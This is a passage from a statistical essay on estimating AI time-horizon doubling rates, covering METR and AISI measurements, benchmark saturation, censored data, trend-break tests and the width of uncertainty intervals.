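If the model passes nearly everything, the fit does produce a number, but that number depends mostly on the assumed curve. Suppose a model passes 98% of ten-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its odds of success at ten hours are 49 to 1, and the logistic formula gives these horizons for different slopes:

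| Slope *β* | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 hours | 70 hours |
| 1 | 123 hours | 490 hours |
| 0.6 | 651 hours | 6,561 hours |

METR's results imply a slope of about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. For scale, 6,561 hours is more than three working years. All three curves fit the ten-hour tasks equally well, so only the shorter tasks can help to choose between them, and a few odd failures on those tasks can change the slope a lot.

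The bootstrap has the same problem. AISI resampled its tasks and attempts 1,000 times for each model. A random resample of a large suite leaves out any given task about 37% of the time. So if a model has failed only one long task, more than a third of the resamples contain no long failure, and many of those give enormous horizons. This is why the upper ends of the intervals grow so much faster than the lower ends.

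### What six passes prove

Claude Mythos Preview passed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed only five of them every time, but it also passed the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap that keeps horizons measurable.

Six out of six sounds conclusive, but it is a small sample. Treat the six tasks as random draws from all hacking tasks of that length, and let *p* be the model's true success rate on such tasks. The chance of passing all six is *p*⁶. Setting this equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound:

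*p* = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61

A model with a true failure rate of almost 40% on these tasks would still pass all six about 5% of the time. If GPT-5.5's sixth task counts as a failure, the corresponding lower bound on its success rate is only 42%.

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is at least *p* takes ln 0.05 / ln *p* straight passes, rounded up. That is five for 50%, 14 for 80% and 299 for 99%. Mythos Preview's six passes are good evidence that its 50% horizon is at least eight hours, but they are too few to show the same for its 80% horizon, which AISI uses for its trend. Its results on shorter tasks could support a higher figure, but only if success falls off smoothly with task length, as the logistic curve assumes.

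Running the same six tasks again helps surprisingly little. Suppose a model gets six attempts at each, which is METR's current number, and passes all 36. If the attempts were independent, the lower bound would rise to 92%. But attempts at one task tend to end the same way. GPT-5, for instance, had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon. If those were coin flips, the correlation *ρ* between two attempts at the same task is about two thirds. The standard correction for *k* attempts at each of *n* tasks is

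effective sample = *n* · *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *ρ*)

which turns 36 attempts into about eight independent ones and gives a lower bound of roughly 70%. Even with unlimited attempts, six tasks would be worth only nine independent ones, and the bound would stop at about 72%. AISI needs more long tasks, and AISI itself notes that a larger sample might include ones that models find harder or easier than these six.

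The same caution applies to AISI's later estimate that the frontier's 80% horizon was 14 hours with 50 million tokens. As of May, the longest task in the suite took people 12 hours. Unless AISI had added longer tasks before making that estimate, the figure comes from extending the curve past the data.

### METR's 16-hour limit

METR's estimates became very imprecise before any model had solved every task. On 20 February 2026 it published a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from six to 98 hours. Correcting the regularisation mistake in March lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes its width to the task suite being nearly saturated.

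Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software tasks in the suite that take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. This left some failures to fit a curve to, but not many.

The interval is too wide for useful comparisons between models released only a few months apart. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. If we treat that number as exact, a horizon of 12 hours for its successor means a doubling every two months, 66 hours means one every three weeks, and 5.3 hours means one every two and a half years.

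METR had already tried to prevent the problem in January 2026 by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated and says that METR needs to design longer tasks.

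When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, it also posted a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." A plotted value of 20 or 40 hours from that suite is therefore not a reliable data point for fitting a trend, unlike GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes.

### Better models with the same score

Near the top of a benchmark, a large gain in ability changes the score very little. If all tasks are the same length and the slope is 0.6, going from 50% to 54% requires a horizon about 1.3 times as long, while going from 95% to 99% requires one almost 16 times as long. The second gain is almost four doublings, but on a benchmark with 40 tasks it adds fewer than two passes.

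In the spring of 2026, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had similar scores on many hacking benchmarks, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons for the similar scores. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger, but many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated.

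The difference became visible on harder benchmarks for writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known weakness. ExploitBench has 41 weaknesses in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and awards partial credit for each of 16 capabilities, up to running any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym has 898 weaknesses, in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. With these benchmarks included, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for the separate skill of finding weaknesses in source code, so it relied on counts of reported weaknesses, which also rise when companies spend more on looking for them.

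ExploitBench was also solved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model scored 100% on it by September. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells such agents, so he has an interest in saying this, but the speed with which ExploitBench was solved makes his claim easier to believe.

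Anyone looking only at the older benchmarks in April would have thought progress was slowing when it was speeding up. Scores that level off near a benchmark's maximum are therefore no evidence that AI progress has plateaued.

### When 65% is a perfect score

Some benchmarks saturate far below 100% because some of their tasks are impossible. In ExploitGym, models must use a given vulnerability to run code of their choice, but its creators did not remove the vulnerabilities that don't allow this. They told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of the tasks are probably possible. Epoch AI therefore treats 65%, or about 584 of the 898 tasks, as a perfect score. On that basis, a model with a raw score of 60% would already have solved 92% of the possible tasks.

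CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old software flaws, has a milder version of the problem. For each flaw, models have to write code that triggers it and crashes the program. Epoch AI judged about 5% of the flaw descriptions too vague for this, so it treated 95% as the highest achievable score. It suspects the true maximum is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that a crash caused by a different flaw doesn't count.

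The exact ceiling matters most for the strongest models. Suppose a model scores 90%. If the ceiling is 95%, it has passed 18 tasks for each feasible task it failed, but if the ceiling is 92%, it has passed 45. With a slope of 0.6, this three-point difference in the ceiling changes the estimated horizon by a factor of more than four.

In a time-horizon suite, an impossible task looks like a very hard one. If it is long, it lowers the horizons of strong models and hides the fact that they have run out of solvable tasks. If it is short, it makes the fitted curve shallower. And if a fifth or more of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could ever reach 80%, so nobody could have an 80% horizon. One remedy is to add a ceiling *c* to the curve:

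*p* = *c* / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

To estimate *c*, somebody has to check the failed tasks by hand, because nobody can tell from a model's failures alone which tasks are impossible. Broken tasks are also one reason METR does not publish 99% horizons, since even a few would distort them badly.

### Lower bounds on a trend line

When a suite runs out of hard tasks, its result is a lower bound, which statisticians call a censored observation. The standard example is a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers know that each survivor lived at least until the end of the study, but they would be wrong to record that day as the date of death.

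Plotting a lower bound as an ordinary point makes the same mistake. Suppose five models are released four months apart, with true horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and the suite can't measure anything above 8 hours. If the last model is recorded as 8 hours, a least-squares line through the five points gives a doubling time of 5 months instead of 4. If a sixth model follows four months later with a true horizon of 32 hours, and is also recorded as 8, the estimate rises to 6.4 months. The fitted trend keeps slowing with each further release recorded this way, even if the true doubling time stays at four months.

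Using whatever number the logistic curve produces can cause the opposite error. If the curve puts the fifth model at 64 hours instead of 16, the five points give a doubling time of 2.9 months. Leaving out saturated models is safer than either approach but still biased, because it removes models for doing well. In AISI's calculation from METR's data, leaving out Mythos Preview changed the doubling time by only 0.2 months.

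Censored regression uses the lower bound for what it is. An ordinary fit asks how probable each measured horizon is, given the trend line. For a censored model, the fit asks instead how probable it is that the horizon lies anywhere above the bound *L*:

P(ln horizon > ln *L*) = 1 − Φ((ln *L* − *a* − *b* · *t*) / *σ*)

Here *a* + *b* · *t* is the trend line at release date *t*, *σ* is the typical scatter of models around it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line passes well above *L*, this probability is close to one and the model hardly affects the fit. If the line passes below *L*, the model pulls it upwards.

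Saturated results can therefore show that progress is faster than an earlier trend predicted, but not how much faster. AISI had this problem with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Replacing the suite

Evaluators can add longer tasks, but new tasks can also change the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the doubling time since 2023 fell to 131 days, about 20% shorter than before. METR had also changed the software that runs its tests, but found that this explained a relatively small share of the changes in horizons, so most of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

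Running the same models on the old and new suites shows whether switching suites changes the measured horizons. If the new suite gives every model a horizon 30% longer, dividing the new horizons by 1.3 joins the two series without changing the doubling time. If the ratio grows with capability, no single factor can correct the difference. The comparison is also difficult because the strongest available models have saturated the old suite and the weakest fail nearly every new task.

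Test designers can also make progress look fast by accident. They want tasks that current models fail, so those models get unusually low scores and later models can improve easily. Humanity's Last Exam, written to replace saturated tests such as MMLU, accepted questions only after leading models had struggled with them. Understanding AI reports that the best score rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Some of that rise may reflect how its makers chose the questions. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing tasks based only on how long they take humans.

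METR introduced its replacement for the old task suite in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment and colleagues whose title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure", referring to capabilities. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one human working week, and that the length of tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A crude check gives a similar answer. The increase from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But the 12-hour estimate comes from the old suite, close to its limit, and could just as well have been six or 60. The 3.6-month doubling time deserves more weight if all the models used to estimate it were measured on the new tasks.

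In March, Cotra doubted that METR could write enough longer tasks to keep up with models until the end of the year. METR asked some models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. It is also unclear how much harder longer tasks are. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots of difficulty against human time whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks, and METR's update has an appendix on diagnostics.

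Cotra's deeper worry is that time horizon may stop making sense as a measure. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, but they can divide a month-long project, and a project of several years is mostly a collection of shorter ones. If long projects could be divided completely into short ones, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any length, and its horizon would jump from weeks to years with little further improvement. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need, which would require new human completion times for the whole suite and a new trend line.

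## How much does the choice of dates and models change the answer?

Even if evaluators never ran out of hard tasks, the estimated doubling time would still depend on which models the trend line includes. In January 2026, METR published doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days for software tasks. They differed mainly in their start dates, which were 2019, 2023 and 2024 respectively. These doubling times correspond to yearly growth of 3.6-fold, sevenfold and 17-fold. The start date can matter more than the human times, because Witkin's worst case for the human times lengthened the long-run doubling time by only about half.

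Anyone who fits a trend has to choose which start date to use, which models count as frontier, and whether the growth rate can change.

### How noise can look like acceleration

Suppose that time horizons always double every six months and that a new frontier model comes out every three months. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the true horizon then rises by exactly 0.5 per release. The measured horizons are slightly off:

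| Month of release | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True log₂ horizon | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Measured log₂ horizon | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Measured horizon, in hours | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 16.0 |

These errors are small by the field's standards. The largest puts the last model at 16 hours instead of 11.3, while METR's intervals usually extend a factor of two in either direction.

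A least-squares line through all eight models gives a doubling time of 5.8 months, close to the true value. The first five models give 8.8 months and the last four give 3.75. Someone comparing the two periods would conclude that progress had become more than twice as fast, although the true rate had not changed. The last four points lie exactly on a straight line, so the most misleading estimate has an R² of 1.

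The reason is the way a fitted line weights its points:

slope = Σ (*t* − mean *t*) · *y* / Σ (*t* − mean *t*)²

Here *t* is a model's release date and *y* the logarithm of its horizon. The oldest and newest models in the window affect the slope most, and those near the middle hardly affect it. If the last model's horizon is measured at twice its true value and the others are exact, the estimated doubling time falls from six months to 5.1 months with an eight-model window and to 3.75 months with a four-model window.

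The newest model also tends to have the least certain horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor on the public tasks the older model had not mastered, and finds that nearly all of the improvement came from four research-engineering tasks. Leaving out the public tasks therefore shortens the newer model's horizon by about three quarters of a doubling. The same change to the last model in the invented example would lengthen the estimated doubling time from 3.75 months to 5.2.

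Long windows are much less sensitive to such errors, but they estimate an average that may be out of date. If the pace did increase in 2024, a trend line fitted to data from 2019 onward will underestimate the current pace, however precisely it fits.

### METR's estimates by start date

Kwa and colleagues noticed a possible speed-up while still developing their method, when they had only tasks of a minute or longer and models from 2023 and 2024. Using only the 2024 models, they estimated a doubling time of about three months, which they considered too fragile to extrapolate. They therefore wrote very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, and estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

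The trend may still have sped up. OpenAI's o3 was well above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006). But only seven frontier models in the revised paper date from 2024 or 2025, and Kwa and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the faster trend was noise.

The January 2026 update, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gives these doubling times for the old and new task suites, with METR's intervals in brackets:

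| Window starts in | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old results for the three oldest models | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

On both suites, windows that start later give faster trends. METR gives no interval for the windows that start in 2024, which need one most. Its other intervals account for the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts, but they treat the list of models as fixed, so they don't cover the problem in the invented example.

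The difference between the suites also shows how much the models at either end of a window affect the trend. On the new tasks, the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and the estimate for the November version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Lowering the early estimates and raising a late one made the trend line steeper.

Starting with the early GPT-4 models creates another problem. Around 2024, frontier models' time horizons passed through the range of two to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that models need little improvement to gain minutes. This could create a bend even if the pace of improvement stayed the same, but it can't explain much of the bend, because the ability scores in the same analysis match METR's plot.

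AISI's revision from eight months to 4.7 also came with a later start date, as did Lyptus's drop from 9.8 to 5.7.

### Which models belong on the line

METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, usually count a model as frontier if it beat every earlier model when it was released. Which models qualify therefore depends on which ones were tested. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Its May 2026 update had no horizon estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. On the new suite, METR had re-tested only 14 of the 33 models with older estimates, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the models.

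Fitting only record-setting models also favours lucky measurements. If a model sets the record because its horizon was overestimated, slightly better successors are left out of the fit until one of them beats the inflated figure. A long period without a new record adds no points to the fit.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares results from four versions of the data: record-holding models; only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; a daily series that carries the current record forward; and a daily series that draws a straight line from each record to the next. The straight-line series prevents a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four, so the choice of models is probably less of a problem than the choice of dates, at least for models that somebody has tested.

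### Testing for a break

To test for a break, one can compare the fit of a single straight line with that of two lines that meet at some date. The two lines always fit at least as well because they have more adjustable parameters, so they are evidence of a break only if they improve the fit by more than noise would explain.

An ordinary F-test can test whether the trend changed at a particular date if that date was chosen in advance. But people who choose a date because the points seem to bend there have in effect tried every date and kept the most impressive result. With six possible dates, the true p-value can be up to six times the reported one, so a reported 0.03 could really be 0.18.

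In the invented example, the best-fitting break is at the fifth model. An F-test there gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is still only 0.012 after multiplying by six, so even the corrected test finds a break that doesn't exist. With independent random errors, this should happen at most about once in 85 data sets, so the example is unlucky. But real errors are probably not independent, since neighbouring models often share a developer, a training method or the same strengths on a task suite. Runs of similar errors are much more likely to look like a bend. People also look at many benchmarks and write about the ones where progress seems to accelerate.

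A more suitable test repeats the search on simulated data. The analyst generates thousands of series from a single straight line, with the same scatter and tendency for errors to come in runs as the real data, and finds the best break in each. A real break should improve the fit by more than nearly all the breaks found in the simulated series.

Another approach is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

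BIC = *n* · ln(RSS / *n*) + *k* · ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared distances from the fit, and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. A lower BIC is better. A break adds two parameters, a second slope and a date, which raise BIC by 2 · ln *n*, so the closer fit has to lower BIC by more than that.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this test to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates on the 17 record-holders among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Adding the break lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which Epoch AI converts to odds of 5.7 to one in favour of a break.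 When Epoch AI resampled the record-holders, the version with a break had the lower BIC about 80% of the time.

That is decent but not overwhelming evidence. A break lowers the BIC by 3.4 here, compared with 12.5 in the invented example. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and its interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, finds a break in METR's data too. It repeats the analysis a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, and concludes that the version with a break clearly fits better. One odd model is therefore unlikely to be responsible, but noise still could be, since every repetition uses the same measurements. In the invented example, the false break also remains without the last model.

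### Later models stayed on the faster line

The best test is to fix the break date and the slopes, then wait for new models, since those models can't have influenced the choice of break. Kwa and colleagues suggested that a faster trend may have started in 2024, and later models are now available to test this.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's enlarged suite. If the frontier horizon had then doubled every 207 days, the long-run rate, it would have reached about three hours and ten minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If it had doubled every 143 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues had calculated for 2024 models, it would have reached five hours and 20 minutes. METR measured 12 hours. The lower end of its interval and its most pessimistic combination of corrections are both a little over five hours. The comparison relies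 on a single starting model, but a gap this large would be very unlikely if the 207-day trend still held.

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a similar check. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. From there, the slope before the break would lead to a score of 157 by June 2026, and the slope after the break would lead to 163. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5 in the newer data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

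Reasoning models are a plausible cause. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train such models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Many of these problems are in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, using data from 2023 onwards. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, used it to predict the following six months, then added another model and repeated this. On METR's horizons, the capabilities index and a combined mathematics index, the best predictions came from one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as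 well, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no other tools, which is unlike the work they are usually trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend. Still, the three measures that did accelerate all concentrate on programming and mathematics, so they are not three independent confirmations that AI in general sped up.

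### A lasting change or a one-off gain?

Two of the three estimates put the acceleration before the first reasoning models, which seems too early if those models caused it. Epoch AI's best estimate for the index is April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. In the LessWrong analysis of METR's data, half of the estimated break dates fall before late April and 95% before mid-May, though Epoch AI's own estimate for METR's data is October. The LessWrong post notes that several non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend line. One reader suggested that developers had used similar reinforcement learning before models produced long chains of reasoning, perhaps in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

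A simpler explanation is that these tests require the two lines to meet. If a new method causes a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the second line has to start rising before the jump to reach the higher level, so the estimated break can come earlier than its cause. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit this explanation well. Reasoning models started nearly five points higher, and their index then grew by 14 points a year instead of six. Their line, extended backwards, meets the older one in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

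A jump can also make growth look faster than it is. In the invented example without noise, suppose every horizon from the fifth model onwards is doubled. Horizons still double every six months before and after the jump, but a single line through all eight models gives a doubling time of 4.3 months. The further the window extends past a jump, the less the jump distorts the slope, and a window that starts after the jump avoids the problem. For reasoning models, the jump equalled about nine months of earlier progress on the index. It can't fully explain their faster growth, because their line is also much steeper.

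The more serious objection is that the steeper slope could be temporary. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that developers are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training a model. A developer can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total, but the next hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. Growth that depends on such increases would have to slow once reinforcement learning became a large share of the total, unless developers found cheaper methods. Popst also notes that the index accelerated at least 18 months before AI could have made researchers much faster, so the acceleration is unlikely to have come from AI improving itself.

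Kwa and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2025, calling it a "one-time boost" from "low-hanging fruit". But they thought training models to act as agents was more likely to raise the long-run growth rate, since it may improve horizons more cheaply than training larger models.

The fast pace shows no clear sign of slowing so far. The index rose in a roughly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, through 13 record-holding reasoning models. By the beginning of September 2026, the line had reached 165 points, while the record in Epoch AI's data was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. None of the 13 models was that far from the line at release, and 162.5 is near the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-holder (162 to about 171). But the record always falls behind the line between releases, and it was almost four points short in November 2025, just before Gemini 3 Pro.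 The shortfall may therefore only reflect the wait for the next model, although a fit to record-holders would be slow to show a real slowdown. Faisal's report of horizons doubling every 3.6 months that autumn also suggests that the fast pace continued.

The break is therefore probably real, at least for programming and mathematics. Two years of fast growth do not show how long that growth will last, and Popst's argument does not include a date for the slowdown.

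### The bend in Anthropic's own line

A dispute about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how the choice of models can change the question. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Anthropic's analysis, which used the company's own version of the capabilities index with some unpublished benchmarks added. Mythos Preview came out well above the clear trend that earlier Claude models had followed. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI. It had interviewed the people involved but said it could not publish the supporting details.

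Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the results to Epoch AI's scale and compared them with other companies' models. Claude models had long scored well below OpenAI's, but Mythos Preview was now narrowly ahead. He thought Anthropic had caught up and the field had not accelerated. Catching up could explain the steeper trend, because a developer that is six months behind and closes the gap in a year makes 18 months of progress in 12. Its line becomes 1.5 times as steep even if everybody else keeps the same pace.

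Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. Thezvi accepts the comparison but thinks Claude should be judged against earlier Claudes. Those models had weaknesses that lowered their scores on the index, and Mythos Preview presumably shares them. If it no longer scores below its rivals, something has changed, and people should expect more from later Claude models. Thezvi attributes the jump to Anthropic learning to use a larger model well.

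Epoch AI's later figures show both effects in Anthropic's public models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in late May 2026, four points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Twelve days later, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. This raised Anthropic's best public score by almost five points but the record for the whole field by less than one, and the new score was half a point above the field's existing trend.

Naam's reading is therefore better for forecasting what the best available AI will be able to do, while thezvi's matters more for forecasting Anthropic's next model. A developer can catch up only once, so its jump to the front and the larger model behind that jump are weak evidence of how fast the field will move afterwards.

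## How wide should the uncertainty interval be?

AISI published its 4.7-month doubling time without an uncertainty interval. METR publishes intervals for most of its doubling times, but they cover only some of the ways a forecast can go wrong. Four things are uncertain: how long one model's horizon is, how steeply the fitted line rises, whether growth is exponential, and what horizon a future model will have. An interval for one of these does not show how uncertain the others are.

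The error bars on METR's and AISI's charts show the uncertainty for individual models. They are calculated by bootstrapping, so they account for chance in the choice of tasks but not for errors in the human completion times or a badly chosen success curve.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's whole calculation. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, lengthening by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were taken into account. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Whether METR's strongest contractors took on the hardest tasks remains untested. If they did, the listed times for those tasks are too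 short for an average professional, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one.

### The standard error of a slope

The uncertainty in a doubling time comes from the uncertainty in the slope of the trend line. If the models scatter independently around a straight line, the standard error of the slope is

standard error = *s* / √(Σ (*t* − mean *t*)²)

Here *t* is each model's release date in months, and *s* is a model's typical distance from the line in doublings. The error is smaller when models lie closer to the line, when there are more of them, and especially when their release dates are further apart.

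In an invented example, which does not reproduce AISI's data or interval, six models are released three months apart and the fitted doubling time is 4.7 months. The scatter is half a doubling, so a typical model is about 40% above the fitted line or 30% below it. The release dates are 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 months, and the squared distances from their mean add up to 157.5. The standard error of the growth rate is 0.5 / √157.5, or 0.040 doublings per month. With only six points, a 95% range extends 2.78 standard errors either way, so the growth rate is 0.213 ± 0.111 doublings per month. This gives a doubling time between 3.1 and 9.8 months. The range extends further above 4.7 months than below it because the doubling time is one divided by the growth rate.

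Twelve models at the same spacing narrow the range to between 4.1 and 5.5 months, mostly because they cover a longer period. If all twelve had come out within the original 15 months, the range would still be 3.6 to 6.9 months. With four models three months apart, the range would run from a doubling time of 1.9 months to no growth at all.

Over two years, a doubling time of 4.7 months means 34-fold growth. The six-model range runs from about 5-fold to over 200-fold. An actual model's horizon would be even less certain, because it would also fall somewhat above or below the trend line.

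Several published intervals are much narrower than this. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post that applies METR's approach to the WeirdML programming benchmark, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's results in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* and found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

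| Estimate | Doubling time in months (95% range) | Growth over two years | Main source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 | 6.8 (5.5–7.9) | 8- to 21-fold | choice of tasks, variation between attempts |
| METR's new suite, from 2023 | 4.3 (3.5–5.3) | 23- to 113-fold | choice of tasks, variation between attempts |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons*, from 2023 | 4.8 (3.8–5.8) | 18- to 80-fold | choice of tasks |
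| Moss, from METR's data | 4.3 (3.7–5.1) | 26- to 90-fold | task difficulties and model abilities, estimated together |
| AISI, from late 2024 | 4.7 (none published) | – | – |
| Invented example with six models | 4.7 (3.1–9.8) | 5- to over 200-fold | scatter of models around the line |

Most of these ranges hold the models fixed and show how the doubling time would change with other tasks, whereas the slope formula shows how it would change with other models. For the ten horizons in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which have a scatter of 0.36 doublings around the trend line, the formula gives a range of 4.3 to 5.6 months. The published range is wider because it includes chance in the choice of tasks, which can tilt the whole line without increasing the scatter around it. A complete interval would have to include uncertainty from the choice of both tasks and models.

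### Models tested on the same tasks share errors

When one model does better or worse on a task than the task's length would predict, other models tend to as well. Kwa and colleagues measured this difference for each model on each task and found an average correlation of 0.38 between models.

In April 2026, critics called METR's confidence intervals "egregious". They pointed out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. A METR researcher agreed that the intervals were large but replied that most of the uncertainty came from the task suite, so differences between models were generally significant. He thought METR needed a better way to present the uncertainty.

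The reply is right in principle, but the size of the effect depends on how much error the models share. If each log horizon has a standard error *σ* and the errors of two models have correlation *r*, then

standard error of the difference = *σ* · √(2 · (1 − *r*))

If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are independent, the ratio between two horizons is uncertain by a factor of 2.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.38, the factor is 2.2, and at 0.8 it is 1.5. The ratio is less uncertain than a single horizon only when the correlation exceeds one half. Successive frontier models probably share more error than the average pair, but Kwa, more cautious than his colleague, wrote in METR's January 2026 note that the error bars for comparisons are only "a bit smaller", and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous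 best.

A joint bootstrap over tasks would settle arguments about overlapping error bars. It draws one random set of tasks, calculates every model's horizon on that set, fits the trend line and repeats this thousands of times. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4 in 99% of the draws, the overlap of their separate bars would not matter. The bars can't show this because METR resamples the tasks independently for each model, as Barry explains in METR's analysis of modelling assumptions.

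A joint bootstrap would show how much of the shared error cancels out of the doubling time. It won't cancel completely, because chance results on the longest tasks mainly affect the newest and strongest models, which changes the slope of the fitted line. The bootstrap would also show how much AISI's 4.7-month doubling time depends on six tasks of eight hours or more.

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 was a small test of this. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was only two days above the lower end of the old interval, even though METR had expanded its old suite rather than replacing it with unrelated tasks.

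### AISI's leave-one-out check

AISI tested how much its estimate depends on individual models by refitting the trend with each model left out in turn, using only models from before Claude Mythos Preview. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that the trend isn't produced by a single model, such as one with a badly measured horizon.

AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months is not a confidence interval. Consider six more invented models, again three months apart, with horizons of 0.1, 0.7, 0.6, 2.5, 2.9 and 2.9 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Their fitted doubling time is 4.7 months, and leaving out one model at a time gives 4.1 to 5.0 months, the same numbers as AISI's, but the slope formula gives a 95% range of 3.1 to 9.7 months.

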